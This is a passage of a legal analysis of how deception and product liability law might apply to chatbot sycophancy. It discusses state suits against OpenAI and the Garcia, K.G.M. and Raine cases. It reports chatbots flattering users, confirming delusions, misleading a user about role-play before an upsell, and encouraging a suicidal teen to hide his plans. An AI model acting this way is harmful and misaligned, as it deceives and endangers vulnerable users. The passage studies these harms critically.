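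Part of California's case is still relevant to sycophancy. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict monitoring and secure testing, then ignored its own policies. If that theory succeeds, another state could similarly compare OpenAI's public statements about flattery with its internal tests.

None of these state suits against chatbot makers has reached trial, so their claims are still allegations. A court could accept California's version of events without deciding whether the claims in Florida or Iowa are valid.

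### The deception test

Most states use a test for deception close to the one the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in a 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about a product. Florida's courts phrase the last part slightly differently and ask whether the practice is likely to mislead consumers "to the consumer's detriment."

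A state does not ordinarily have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular person believed the statement. If a company aims its message at a certain group, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. An advertisement about teenagers' safety should be judged as a reasonable parent or teenager would read it. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health and safety are material.

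Some states require proof of intent or willfulness when a company is accused of omitting a fact. Iowa and Arizona prohibit concealing a material fact when the company intends others to rely on the concealment, and Kansas requires a willful failure to state the fact. In those states, evidence of what OpenAI knew about sycophancy, and when, could decide the claim.

### Claims that the chatbot is safe

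Public promises of safety are the easiest for states to challenge. Florida cites a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI said "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default," and a web page where the company calls safety core to its mission. The state needs to show that a reasonable parent would take the post to mean that the default settings protect teenagers from serious harm, and that those settings do not.

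OpenAI's main defense will probably be that such statements are puffery, praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a misleading claim of fact when it ran with advertisements that compared sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected customers' choices.

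By that standard, calling safety "core to our mission" is probably puffery, because it describes an attitude that nobody can measure. The claim about teenagers is more specific, because "by default" refers to settings that an expert can test. OpenAI would point to the word "helps" and argue that it never promised complete protection. The state would have a much better case if it could show that the default settings often failed in long conversations and that OpenAI knew this when it published the post.

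Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" falls in between. No one would take it literally, but a user might reasonably conclude that the answers are as dependable as an expert's. That matters for excessive validation because a good expert tells clients when they are wrong. The phrase would be stronger evidence alongside the posts in which, according to Florida, OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing health care.

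Claims about testing may be the most useful for a sycophancy case. Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested ChatGPT adequately. In support, it alleges that OpenAI compressed the original safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before Google's competing model, and that Altman overruled employees who wanted more time. OpenAI released the April 2025 update without testing for sycophancy, and afterward promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release. A state could use discovery to find out whether OpenAI kept that promise.

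When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent in tests designed to provoke them. Texas pursued Pieces Technologies over a similar kind of figure, its hallucination rate. A year after OpenAI's report, Pulipaka and colleagues recorded a much higher rate of sycophancy for GPT-6 Astra, but they tested a different model with different conversations, so their result does not show that OpenAI's figure was false. A state would have to show that OpenAI's own test was unsound or that the company left out worse results. Since experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy, a company that explains how it calculated its figure has a fairly good defense.

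### Silence about a known tendency to flatter

If a company makes no promises about safety and doesn't mention that its chatbot tends to side with the user, deception law treats that silence less strictly than a half-truth. Advertising the chatbot as a good source of honest feedback without disclosing this tendency is misleading, but the omission is much harder to attack if the company advertises only that the chatbot writes quickly.

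*International Harvester*, the tractor case, shows the limit of deception claims based on silence. The FTC reasoned that anyone who sells a product implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose, so silence about a serious hazard can be deceptive. But it rejected the deception charge because the accidents were so rare that it considered the tractors fit for ordinary use.

Chatbot flattery is far more common than the exploding fuel in *International Harvester*. If a quarter of a chatbot's conversations about relationships are sycophantic, as Anthropic found with Claude, a state can plausibly argue that the product is not fit for advice on that subject. The argument is weaker for flattery's worst results, because deaths and psychotic episodes may be as rare among chatbot users as burns were among tractor owners. A state that accuses a company of hiding a risk of psychosis would face the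 same problem as in *International Harvester*.

OpenAI could also deny that it hid anything. It published two accounts of the sycophantic update within days of withdrawing it, and newspapers around the world covered them. But few users read a company's blog before asking its chatbot for personal advice, and a later update may behave differently from the one OpenAI described. New Mexico's judge took a similar view of Meta's public reports on harmful posts.

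The state would still need to show that the flattery is material. The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues offers some evidence. People who saw the banner were a little less inclined to return to the chatbot, which suggests that such information is likely to affect their choices. A company could respond that the effect was small and that many people in the other experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues picked the sycophantic version. But those people had not been told which version flattered them, so their choice does not show that they would have ignored the information.

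The FTC's July 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering could strengthen this theory. Training that makes a chatbot lean toward the user's opinion might count as steering. But a company would say that it never chose the direction, since the chatbot leans left for one user and right for another.

### The flattering answer itself

A state could also argue that the chatbot's answer is itself deceptive, without relying on the company's advertisements. It would first have to show that the company is responsible for what its chatbot says. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) provides some support. In that case, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia made an airline pay after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the decision does not bind any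 American court, and it concerned a company's statement about its own prices. A chatbot's opinion of a user's business plan is further from anything the company decided to say.

Many sycophantic answers also contain no false statement. When a chatbot tells the woman who wants to stop her blood thinner that she knows her own body best, no witness can prove the sentence untrue. The danger is that it encourages her to stop taking the drug. A court could find that the reply gave a misleading overall impression, for instance that stopping was medically reasonable, but it would have to infer that from the whole conversation.

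Praise raises a similar problem, because the law usually treats it as opinion. Telling a user that a restaurant plan is "ready for investors" can still mislead if it implies that someone competent has checked the numbers. The state could argue that the answer looked like an assessment but was partly the result of training that rewarded pleasing users. Reinforcement learning can have this effect, but it would be difficult to prove that it did so in a particular answer. The chatbot might instead have praised the plan because its training data include a lot of enthusiastic business writing.

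The statement must also be material, meaning that it affects people's decisions about a product or service. Telling a user he was right in a quarrel with his brother usually doesn't affect a purchase. But when Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was role-playing, he was asking about the reliability of the service itself, and ChatGPT reassured him. It then told him to upgrade, and he paid. If the same thing happened to someone in Florida, the state would have a false statement about the product followed by a sale, which is close to ordinary consumer fraud.

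Florida's broader claim, that ChatGPT deceives people by saying "I" and using emotional language, is much weaker because most adults know they are talking to software. The claim would be stronger if the state limited it to young children and people who are losing touch with reality, who may not know this. Even then, it would not cover excessive validation, because a chatbot can flatter without claiming to have feelings.

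### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

ChatGPT displays a short notice under the text box that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements contain no such warning. OpenAI will argue that no reasonable person who has seen the notice would trust an answer blindly.

One court has accepted a version of that argument. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI before trial, partly because the company's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. But the journalist, who had reason to doubt the answer and soon established that it was false, was in a very different position from a user who has spent six weeks hearing from a chatbot that his neighbor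 is sending him signals.

Disclaimers protect companies less under consumer protection law than this case might suggest. The FTC looks at the overall impression a company gives, and small print does not cure a false headline. If a misleading advertisement attracts a customer, telling the truth later may not undo the violation. A parent who lets a child use ChatGPT because of the post about teenagers' safety has decided before seeing any notice.

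The notice also warns of the wrong problem. Suppose a bathroom scale has a label saying its readings may be inaccurate. A buyer would expect it to read a little high on some days and a little low on others. If the maker knows the scale usually reads five pounds light because customers prefer that, the label is itself misleading. Similarly, "can make mistakes" suggests random errors, which a user can catch by looking up a date or a dosage. It gives him no reason to suspect that the chatbot agreed with him because he had shown which answer he wanted.

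An accurate disclaimer might read, "This chatbot tends to take your side, even when you are wrong." That would answer much of the complaint that the company failed to disclose this tendency, but it would not excuse a company that kept advertising its chatbot as an honest adviser.

### What a state would gain by proving deception

Deception is easier to prove than unfairness when the state can point to a specific promise and an internal document that contradicts it. The state then avoids most of the dispute about causation. It also does not have to weigh the harm against the comfort some users get from validation, or show that users could not have avoided the harm. It can answer a free-speech defense more simply, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising and the state is objecting to what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, not to what ChatGPT said to users. That advantage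 largely disappears if the state calls the flattering answer itself the deception.

The penalties could be large. Florida allows up to $10,000 per violation, twice New Mexico's maximum, so counting violations as they were counted in New Mexico's child safety trial would allow twice the penalty for the same number of misled users.

But a company can cure a deception by telling the truth. OpenAI could delete its safety claims, add an honest warning and leave the model unchanged. Judging by the banner experiment, ChatGPT would then influence its users about as much as before. Proving that an advertisement was false doesn't guarantee a change to the product, though a judge can sometimes order more than accurate advertising, especially after repeated violations, and a company facing large penalties may agree to change its product in a settlement.

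Winning a deception case might not help the man with the porch light. He might never have seen an OpenAI advertisement, and by the fourth week he would probably have taken a warning about flattery as part of the plot against him. To stop the chatbot from confirming his delusion, a state would have to challenge its design through an unfairness or product-defect claim.

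## Is a chatbot a product, and does the answer matter?

A strict liability claim can succeed only if a product caused the injury. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, and chatbots are even harder to classify because they affect users mainly through words, which courts have long refused to treat as products.

### Why strict liability covers goods but not services or ideas

American strict product liability grew out of two California cases. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a soda bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court upheld her verdict because the jury could infer that the bottler had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued that she should not have had to show carelessness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay in favor of extending product liability to social media, sets out his reasons.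 A manufacturer can anticipate and guard against hazards that the public cannot. An injury can ruin the person who suffers it, but the manufacturer can insure against it as a cost of doing business.

Traynor's view became law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit its user in the forehead. Traynor wrote for the court that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the people hurt are "powerless to protect themselves." Most other states later adopted strict liability.

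Much of this reasoning fits chatbots. Users cannot inspect how a company trained a model, and the company can test it before release and spread the cost of injuries among its customers. Insurance may be harder to obtain than Traynor assumed. Henson argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that ordinary business policies typically exclude mental and emotional harm, though she expects demand for such coverage to grow.

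Courts did not extend strict liability to services. Someone who hires a surgeon or an accountant deals with that person directly and receives personalized work, so she has a better chance of showing what went wrong. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that courts may adopt or reject, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." It also treats things such as electricity as products when people buy and use them much like tangible goods.

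Courts have excluded ideas from product liability for a different reason. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court held that the printed book was a product but the information in it was not. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. They distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. They added that software might also be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce.

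A chatbot can resemble either the chart or the book. If the woman with the blood thinner asks how long the drug stays in her body, she is using the chatbot much as a pilot uses a chart. When she says she wants to stop taking the drug and the chatbot encourages her, the reply is closer to the advice in a book.

### The split over software

In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed the product liability claims in California's coordinated social media cases. The plaintiffs had sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over features that allegedly addicted children. Kuhl reasoned that the platforms are not tangible and do not resemble electricity, because the companies deal directly with their users and their algorithms tailor the experience to each one. She also thought the tests for a defective design assume a product with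 a settled function, whereas a grandmother may use a platform only to see pictures of her grandchildren and a business may use it to find customers. She considered negligence a better fit because the plaintiffs were accusing the companies of deliberate conduct. She compared using product liability law to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole," a line that SCOCAblog quotes and disputes.

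A month later, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took another approach in the parallel federal cases, examining the platforms' functions one at a time and declining to classify whole platforms. A function such as parental controls could count as a product because it resembled features of tangible goods, but a claim about ideas or content could not go forward on that theory.

In *Neville v. Snap*, families alleged that Snapchat's design had helped dealers sell fentanyl to minors, who died. Another judge in Los Angeles called the choice between a tangible product and a service a "false dichotomy," because neither term describes Snapchat well. The Restatement's definition of a product predates such technology. The judge let the product claims continue without deciding whether Snapchat was a product, because that depended on facts the parties had not yet developed.

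All three were rulings on the pleadings by trial judges, so none binds other courts. Kuhl's reasoning would cause chatbot plaintiffs the most trouble, because people use ChatGPT for even more purposes than social media and it writes a new answer for each user. SCOCAblog replies to Kuhl that every user gets the same underlying software, however different the results, and that no human professional exercises judgment for any of them. That is a good argument for treating a notification system as a product. It helps less with sycophancy, because it depends on separating the software from its output, and flattery reaches the user only as output.

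In an earlier case, *Rodgers v. Laura & John Arnold Foundation* (2019), a federal judge in New Jersey rejected a product liability claim over a program that scored the risk of releasing criminal defendants before trial. The judge classified the scores as "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations." A federal appeals court affirmed the following year, partly because nobody distributed the program commercially. OpenAI does sell ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's answers, like the program's scores, are guidance and recommendations.

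### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot concerns Sewell Setzer III, who began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, and some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told his favorite character that he could come home to her right away. The chatbot urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

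His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and allegedly supplied technology for the app. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that her allegations were true in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She separated the complaints about content, which were the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from the complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent material, and used characters that the company had programmed with human mannerisms.

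Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The judge there treated the app as a product because the claim did not concern any idea the app expressed. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Sewell, only the alleged design defects had made them possible. She therefore treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

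Conway allowed the claims for strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death and unjust enrichment to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She rejected only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress on its merits, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and had targeted Sewell rather than his mother.

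A claim under Florida's consumer protection statute also survived. Garcia had alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. Conway did not discuss the statute's exclusion for personal injury and death, which could have limited Garcia to losses such as the subscription fees.

In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal early, and on January 7, 2026, the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*), so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope." The ruling does not bind the Florida state court hearing the attorney general's suit against OpenAI, though the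 state can cite it to support its defective design claim.

Later plaintiffs have followed Garcia's approach. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI on behalf of the estate of Tiru Chabba, who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Rinkerman, Joshi alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions and affirmed his belief that he was sane and rational, which would be extreme excessive validation. She argues that ChatGPT is a product partly because OpenAI calls it one. Kuhl rejected a similar argument in 2023, reasoning that a company's label for its software does not settle its legal classification.

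### Is sycophancy a design choice or an idea?

Lawyers have read the *Garcia* ruling differently. Garcia's lawyers announced in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the language model itself is a product. That goes further than Conway's order, which refers to the app and excludes the ideas in it. A commentary reposted as Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* takes the product claim to cover missing age checks and content controls, but not the conversations. That reading is too narrow because it omits the human mannerisms Conway listed.

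The characters' mannerisms are the closest thing to sycophancy in the order. They included stuttering to convey nervousness and sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh." Sewell saw these only as text, yet Conway grouped them with the design complaints. When she considered Google's liability, she also accepted at the pleading stage that the language model's humanlike nature could be a defect in a component. A plaintiff could argue that sycophancy is the same kind of defect. The company trains the tendency into the model, every copy has it, and engineers can measure and reduce it.

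The company has a strong counterargument that reducing sycophancy changes the content of the chatbot's replies. It could delete every "Uhm" without changing a character's message, but to make the chatbot less sycophantic toward the woman with the blood thinner, it would have to replace "you know your own body best" with a different idea, such as a warning about strokes. An expert can also show that an app lacks age checks without reading any conversations, but judging whether a reply is too validating usually requires deciding whether the user deserved the agreement.

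An expert may be able to prove the defect without judging any particular reply. Suppose the expert submits the same restaurant plan to a chatbot a thousand times. In half the trials the user says he loves the plan, and in the other half he says he has doubts. If the chatbot rates the plan much higher when the user says he loves it, it is responding to his stated opinion, since the plan has not changed. The expert does not need to know whether the restaurant would succeed. A bathroom scale that gave lower readings to people who wanted to lose weight would be defective for the same reason, and its readings would not be considered ideas.

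This kind of test would make a sycophantic chatbot more like the software the *Winter* court had in mind, at least where the company designed the chatbot to give honest assessments. It would work less well for conversations about grief or loneliness, because a considerate adviser also speaks differently to a hopeful person than to a frightened one.

A judge who followed Conway would probably let a sycophancy claim proceed if the complaint focused on how the company trained and tested the model, but a judge who followed Kuhl would not. Even under Conway's approach, it would be hard to separate the model's design from its words at trial, because the plaintiff would have to refer to the words she read to explain how the design hurt her.

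### How K.G.M. won without a product claim

*K.G.M. v. Meta* was a test case for thousands of similar suits in California. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her case went to trial on negligence and negligent failure to warn because Kuhl had dismissed the product claims.

The companies tried to end the case before trial. According to Judge Kuhl's November 2025 ruling in *P.F. v. Meta Platforms* (Los Angeles County Superior Court), K.G.M. testified that Instagram's infinite scroll had harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and that social media had added to her anxiety, depression and insecurity. Her mother, who learned of the dangers from a television program, testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier. Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to content.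 Kuhl answered that a feature could cause harm by driving compulsive use, even if the content was also harmful, and left causation to the jury.

In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so an appeals court could still reverse it.

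The verdict shows that a plaintiff can win without establishing that the software is a product, but it is less helpful to someone who blames a chatbot's flattery. K.G.M. could argue that infinite scroll would have kept her on Instagram whatever she was watching. A user whose delusion grew because a chatbot kept confirming it cannot separate the feature from the content so easily, even in a negligence claim. The mushroom eaters in *Winter* lost their negligence claim as well as their product claim. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the facts in the book, which it had neither written nor edited. A chatbot company is in a weaker position because its own software composes the answers.

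### What a negligence plaintiff must prove

Unlike strict liability, negligence requires proof that the company owed a duty of care and acted unreasonably. Duty is often easier to prove. California law requires everyone to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others, and courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of public policy. Florida courts recognize a duty when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others that the person can control. Garcia could not show that Character Technologies had custody of Sewell, as a hospital has custody of a patient. Conway still found that she had adequately alleged a duty, because the company had released an app that created a foreseeable danger.

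A company can argue that it could not have foreseen the particular harm. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit over the Florida State shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him. If the conversations covered weapons and the busiest time on campus, as Joshi alleges, her lawyers can respond that OpenAI's systems held the warning signs. They would still have to show that a reasonable company would have built a way to detect and act on them.

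Negligence requires unreasonable conduct, and that requirement matters most when a company has been careful. A jury could easily call OpenAI careless for releasing the April 2025 update despite its testers' unease. Suppose another company tests every model for sycophancy, delays any that do badly and consults psychiatrists, but its chatbot still encourages a patient to stop taking a drug. The patient would probably lose a negligence claim. Under strict liability, the company's care would be no defense if the design failed the legal test for a defect.

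Strict liability would be most valuable to the earliest victims, who would have the most trouble proving that the harm was foreseeable. By May 2025, OpenAI had published two accounts of the sycophantic update, and it could hardly call the problem unforeseeable after that. Adam Raine died before either account appeared. His parents could point out that researchers had described sycophancy in language models by 2023, but they would need more to show that OpenAI should have foreseen a suicide.

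Treating a chatbot as a product can also bring in more defendants. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a defective product that another company sold through Amazon's website. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff sued Google as the alleged maker of a component. Many small companies build companion apps on models they rent from larger companies. If such a small company has no money, an injured user could try to hold the model's supplier strictly liable for a defective component. In negligence, she would have to prove that the supplier itself was careless.

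Having to prove carelessness can also help a plaintiff, because it makes the company's internal messages, skipped tests and ignored warnings central to the trial. Jurors may find this evidence more persuasive than an expert's account of a reward model. The woman with the blood thinner would therefore have good reason to plead negligence even in a state whose courts treat chatbots as products.

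## Would excessive validation fail the tests for a defective design?

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff still has to prove that its design is defective. American courts use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, judged against safer designs the company could have used. A California plaintiff can win under either test. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who died in April 2025, argue that GPT-4o fails both.

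### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family in October 2025, quotes at length from Adam's chat logs. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late fall he was telling it that he felt lonely and numb. When he wrote in December that the thought of suicide calmed him, ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch." By March he was spending nearly four hours a day with it, and he told it about several suicide attempts. It sometimes suggested that he get help, but it also discussed methods with him. When he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out. In the last days of the chats, he said he didn't want his parents to blame themselves, and ChatGPT answered, "That doesn't mean you owe them survival."

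Some of this is excessive validation. After Adam described when he intended to die, ChatGPT called his choice of date "symbolic" and said it made complete sense. Providing information about methods is a different failure, because a blunt chatbot could have done that too. A jury could therefore find GPT-4o defective for providing that information without deciding anything about sycophancy.

The parents blame the combination of a memory feature, switched on by OpenAI, that stored personal details, along with the model's humanlike expressions of sympathy, its flattery and affirmation of users, and its repeated invitations to send another message. They also blame a change in OpenAI's written rules. The 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with rules under which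 the model should let users feel heard and should not "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025 it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a heading that called for extra care. ChatGPT kept refusing requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics, which the parents offer as proof that OpenAI knew how to make it refuse outright.

The rule change may not be as stark as they suggest. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which may not include every conversation with a suicidal person. The later rules told the model to encourage users to seek support, and the February version barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT broke the company's rules in Adam's case. His parents can answer that a product's design includes how it behaves in practice, and that a rule the model often fails to follow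 is a poor safeguard. They also point out that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose sharply after February, but this is weak evidence because he was becoming more ill at the same time.

The suit has seven counts. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful death claim for the parents' own loss, and a survival action, which lets them pursue claims Adam could have brought had he lived. The parents seek damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

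In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI blamed Adam's death on his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before his death. Adam wrote in the chats that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports the last point.

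Misuse is a weak defense when the company could have foreseen it, and OpenAI could easily have foreseen that a teenager would use a homework tool without asking his parents. Adam once got past a refusal by saying he was building a character, but according to Edelson PC, ChatGPT had already suggested that explanation to him. Contract terms also generally can't excuse a manufacturer from strict liability for a consumer's injury. The 100 referrals may help OpenAI more. A jury could see them as a safeguard that worked but that Adam ignored, or as advice that the rest of the conversation undercut.

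### The coordinated cases and the killing in Connecticut

*Raine* is now one of many suits in a California proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordination of 12 cases from four counties and recommended San Francisco as the site. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's parents and the plaintiff in the Connecticut case opposed it. Murphy froze further challenges to the complaints until the cases had a trial judge. He didn't rule on whether ChatGPT is a product or its design is defective.

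In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the shared legal questions and the exchange of evidence, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. A ruling that the consumer-expectation test does not fit chatbots would therefore affect all the cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, the request for coordination describes eight cases, five of which concern deaths, including those of two minors. One of the survivors is Allan Brooks, the Canadian who came to believe he had discovered a new mathematical theory.

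Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and that their lawyers expected the suits to join the proceeding. By December 1, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33. The claims of defective design remain allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published the same day, described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

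The Connecticut case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in state court, and its suit is among the 12 that Murphy coordinated. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued separately in federal court. Both suits allege that ChatGPT spent months confirming his belief that enemies were conspiring against him. According to Lyons, ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

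OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss Lyons's case or put it on hold because the state case was so similar. Federal courts can do this only in "exceptional" circumstances (Daily Journal, 2026), and Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged violence toward others is not necessarily the same issue as whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The ruling allows both cases to proceed but doesn't decide whether either has merit.

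These two suits test excessive validation more directly than *Raine* does. A rule that ended every conversation about suicide might have saved Adam, but it would have had little effect on a man who wrote mostly about spies and plots. To prevent that harm, OpenAI would have had to make ChatGPT less willing to agree with him.

### What an ordinary user expects

The California Supreme Court set out its two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, a plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, even though the user was doing something with it that the maker intended or should have foreseen.

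The court limited the consumer-expectation test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver had broken her ankles when a wheel of her car collapsed toward her in a collision. Ordinary people don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in that kind of crash, so the court held that the jury should have weighed the design's risks and benefits instead. It reserved the consumer-expectation test for cases where everyday experience shows that a design violated "minimum safety assumptions." That test can still apply to a machine as complex as a car, because ordinary drivers know that a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight. Expert witnesses generally may not tell jurors what ordinary consumers expect.

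Edelson PC presents the failure in *Raine* as something like the exploding car. The firm argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then encourage his suicide, or expect its safety features to weaken with normal use. OpenAI acknowledged the weakening in August 2025, on the day the family first sued, writing that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." Jurors can apply an expectation like this by reading the transcript. They would not need to understand reward models to decide that a chatbot should not tell a paranoid man that his mother wants him dead.

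OpenAI could argue that nobody has a settled expectation of how a chatbot should respond to despair. ChatGPT has existed only since late 2022, and people use it as a tutor, a search engine, a diary and a friend. Someone who wants an editor expects criticism, while someone who has just lost her husband may expect comfort. Many people also like being agreed with, as the preference experiments showed. OpenAI could also say that its notice about mistakes warns users not to expect reliable judgment, although the notice does not warn them about flattery.

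The result under the consumer-expectation test depends heavily on how the judge describes the failure. A chatbot that "encouraged a suicidal boy to hide his plans from his family" falls below almost anyone's minimum. People have no shared view about how much a chatbot should agree with them, so the test is hard to apply to one that "agreed with users somewhat more often than a careful adviser would." It therefore suits the worst transcripts but is close to useless for ordinary flattery, and the restaurant owner whose chatbot praised his business plan would not succeed under it.

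A user's unusual vulnerability complicates even the worst cases. In *Morson v. Superior Court* (2001), health workers had developed allergies to latex gloves. A California appeals court held that the consumer-expectation test did not apply, because jurors would need experts to understand how the gloves caused an allergy in some people and not others. A chatbot maker would compare psychosis to that allergy. Plaintiffs would prefer *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), where another appeals court upheld a verdict for a woman who had contracted toxic shock syndrome from a tampon. The medicine was complicated there too, but the court thought she was entitled to expect that such an ordinary product wouldn't make her gravely ill. Soelberg's case seems closer to *West*, because even a healthy user would not expect a chatbot to tell him that his mother was plotting against him.

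The test will also be harder for future plaintiffs to meet if everyone comes to know that chatbots flatter people and feed delusions, because the ordinary consumer will then expect less safety. A company could defend its design by pointing to chatbots' bad reputation. But a company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers raises the standard by which a jury will judge it.

### Failure to warn

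A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Under strict liability in California, the plaintiff must show the company knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. For negligence, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable company would have warned about it. Adam's parents say OpenAI should have disclosed the risk of emotional dependence, the limits of its safeguards and the particular dangers to minors.

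The parents' evidence of what OpenAI knew is uneven. In the August 2025 post, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakening of its safeguards, so it knew before it published the post, but the post does not show whether it knew before Adam died in April. The parents also quote Sam Altman's remark that young people use ChatGPT as a therapist and that "we haven't figured that out yet." He said this in July 2025, three months after Adam died, so it does not prove what he knew while Adam was alive. OpenAI's internal test results from 2024 and early 2025 would be much better evidence, if discovery produces them.

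Seeborg also pointed out that a duty to warn depends on whether the company knew of the particular risk. OpenAI may have known that ChatGPT could worsen suicidal thoughts without knowing that it could lead to violence against someone else. Soelberg's estate might then win on failure to warn while his mother's estate lost.

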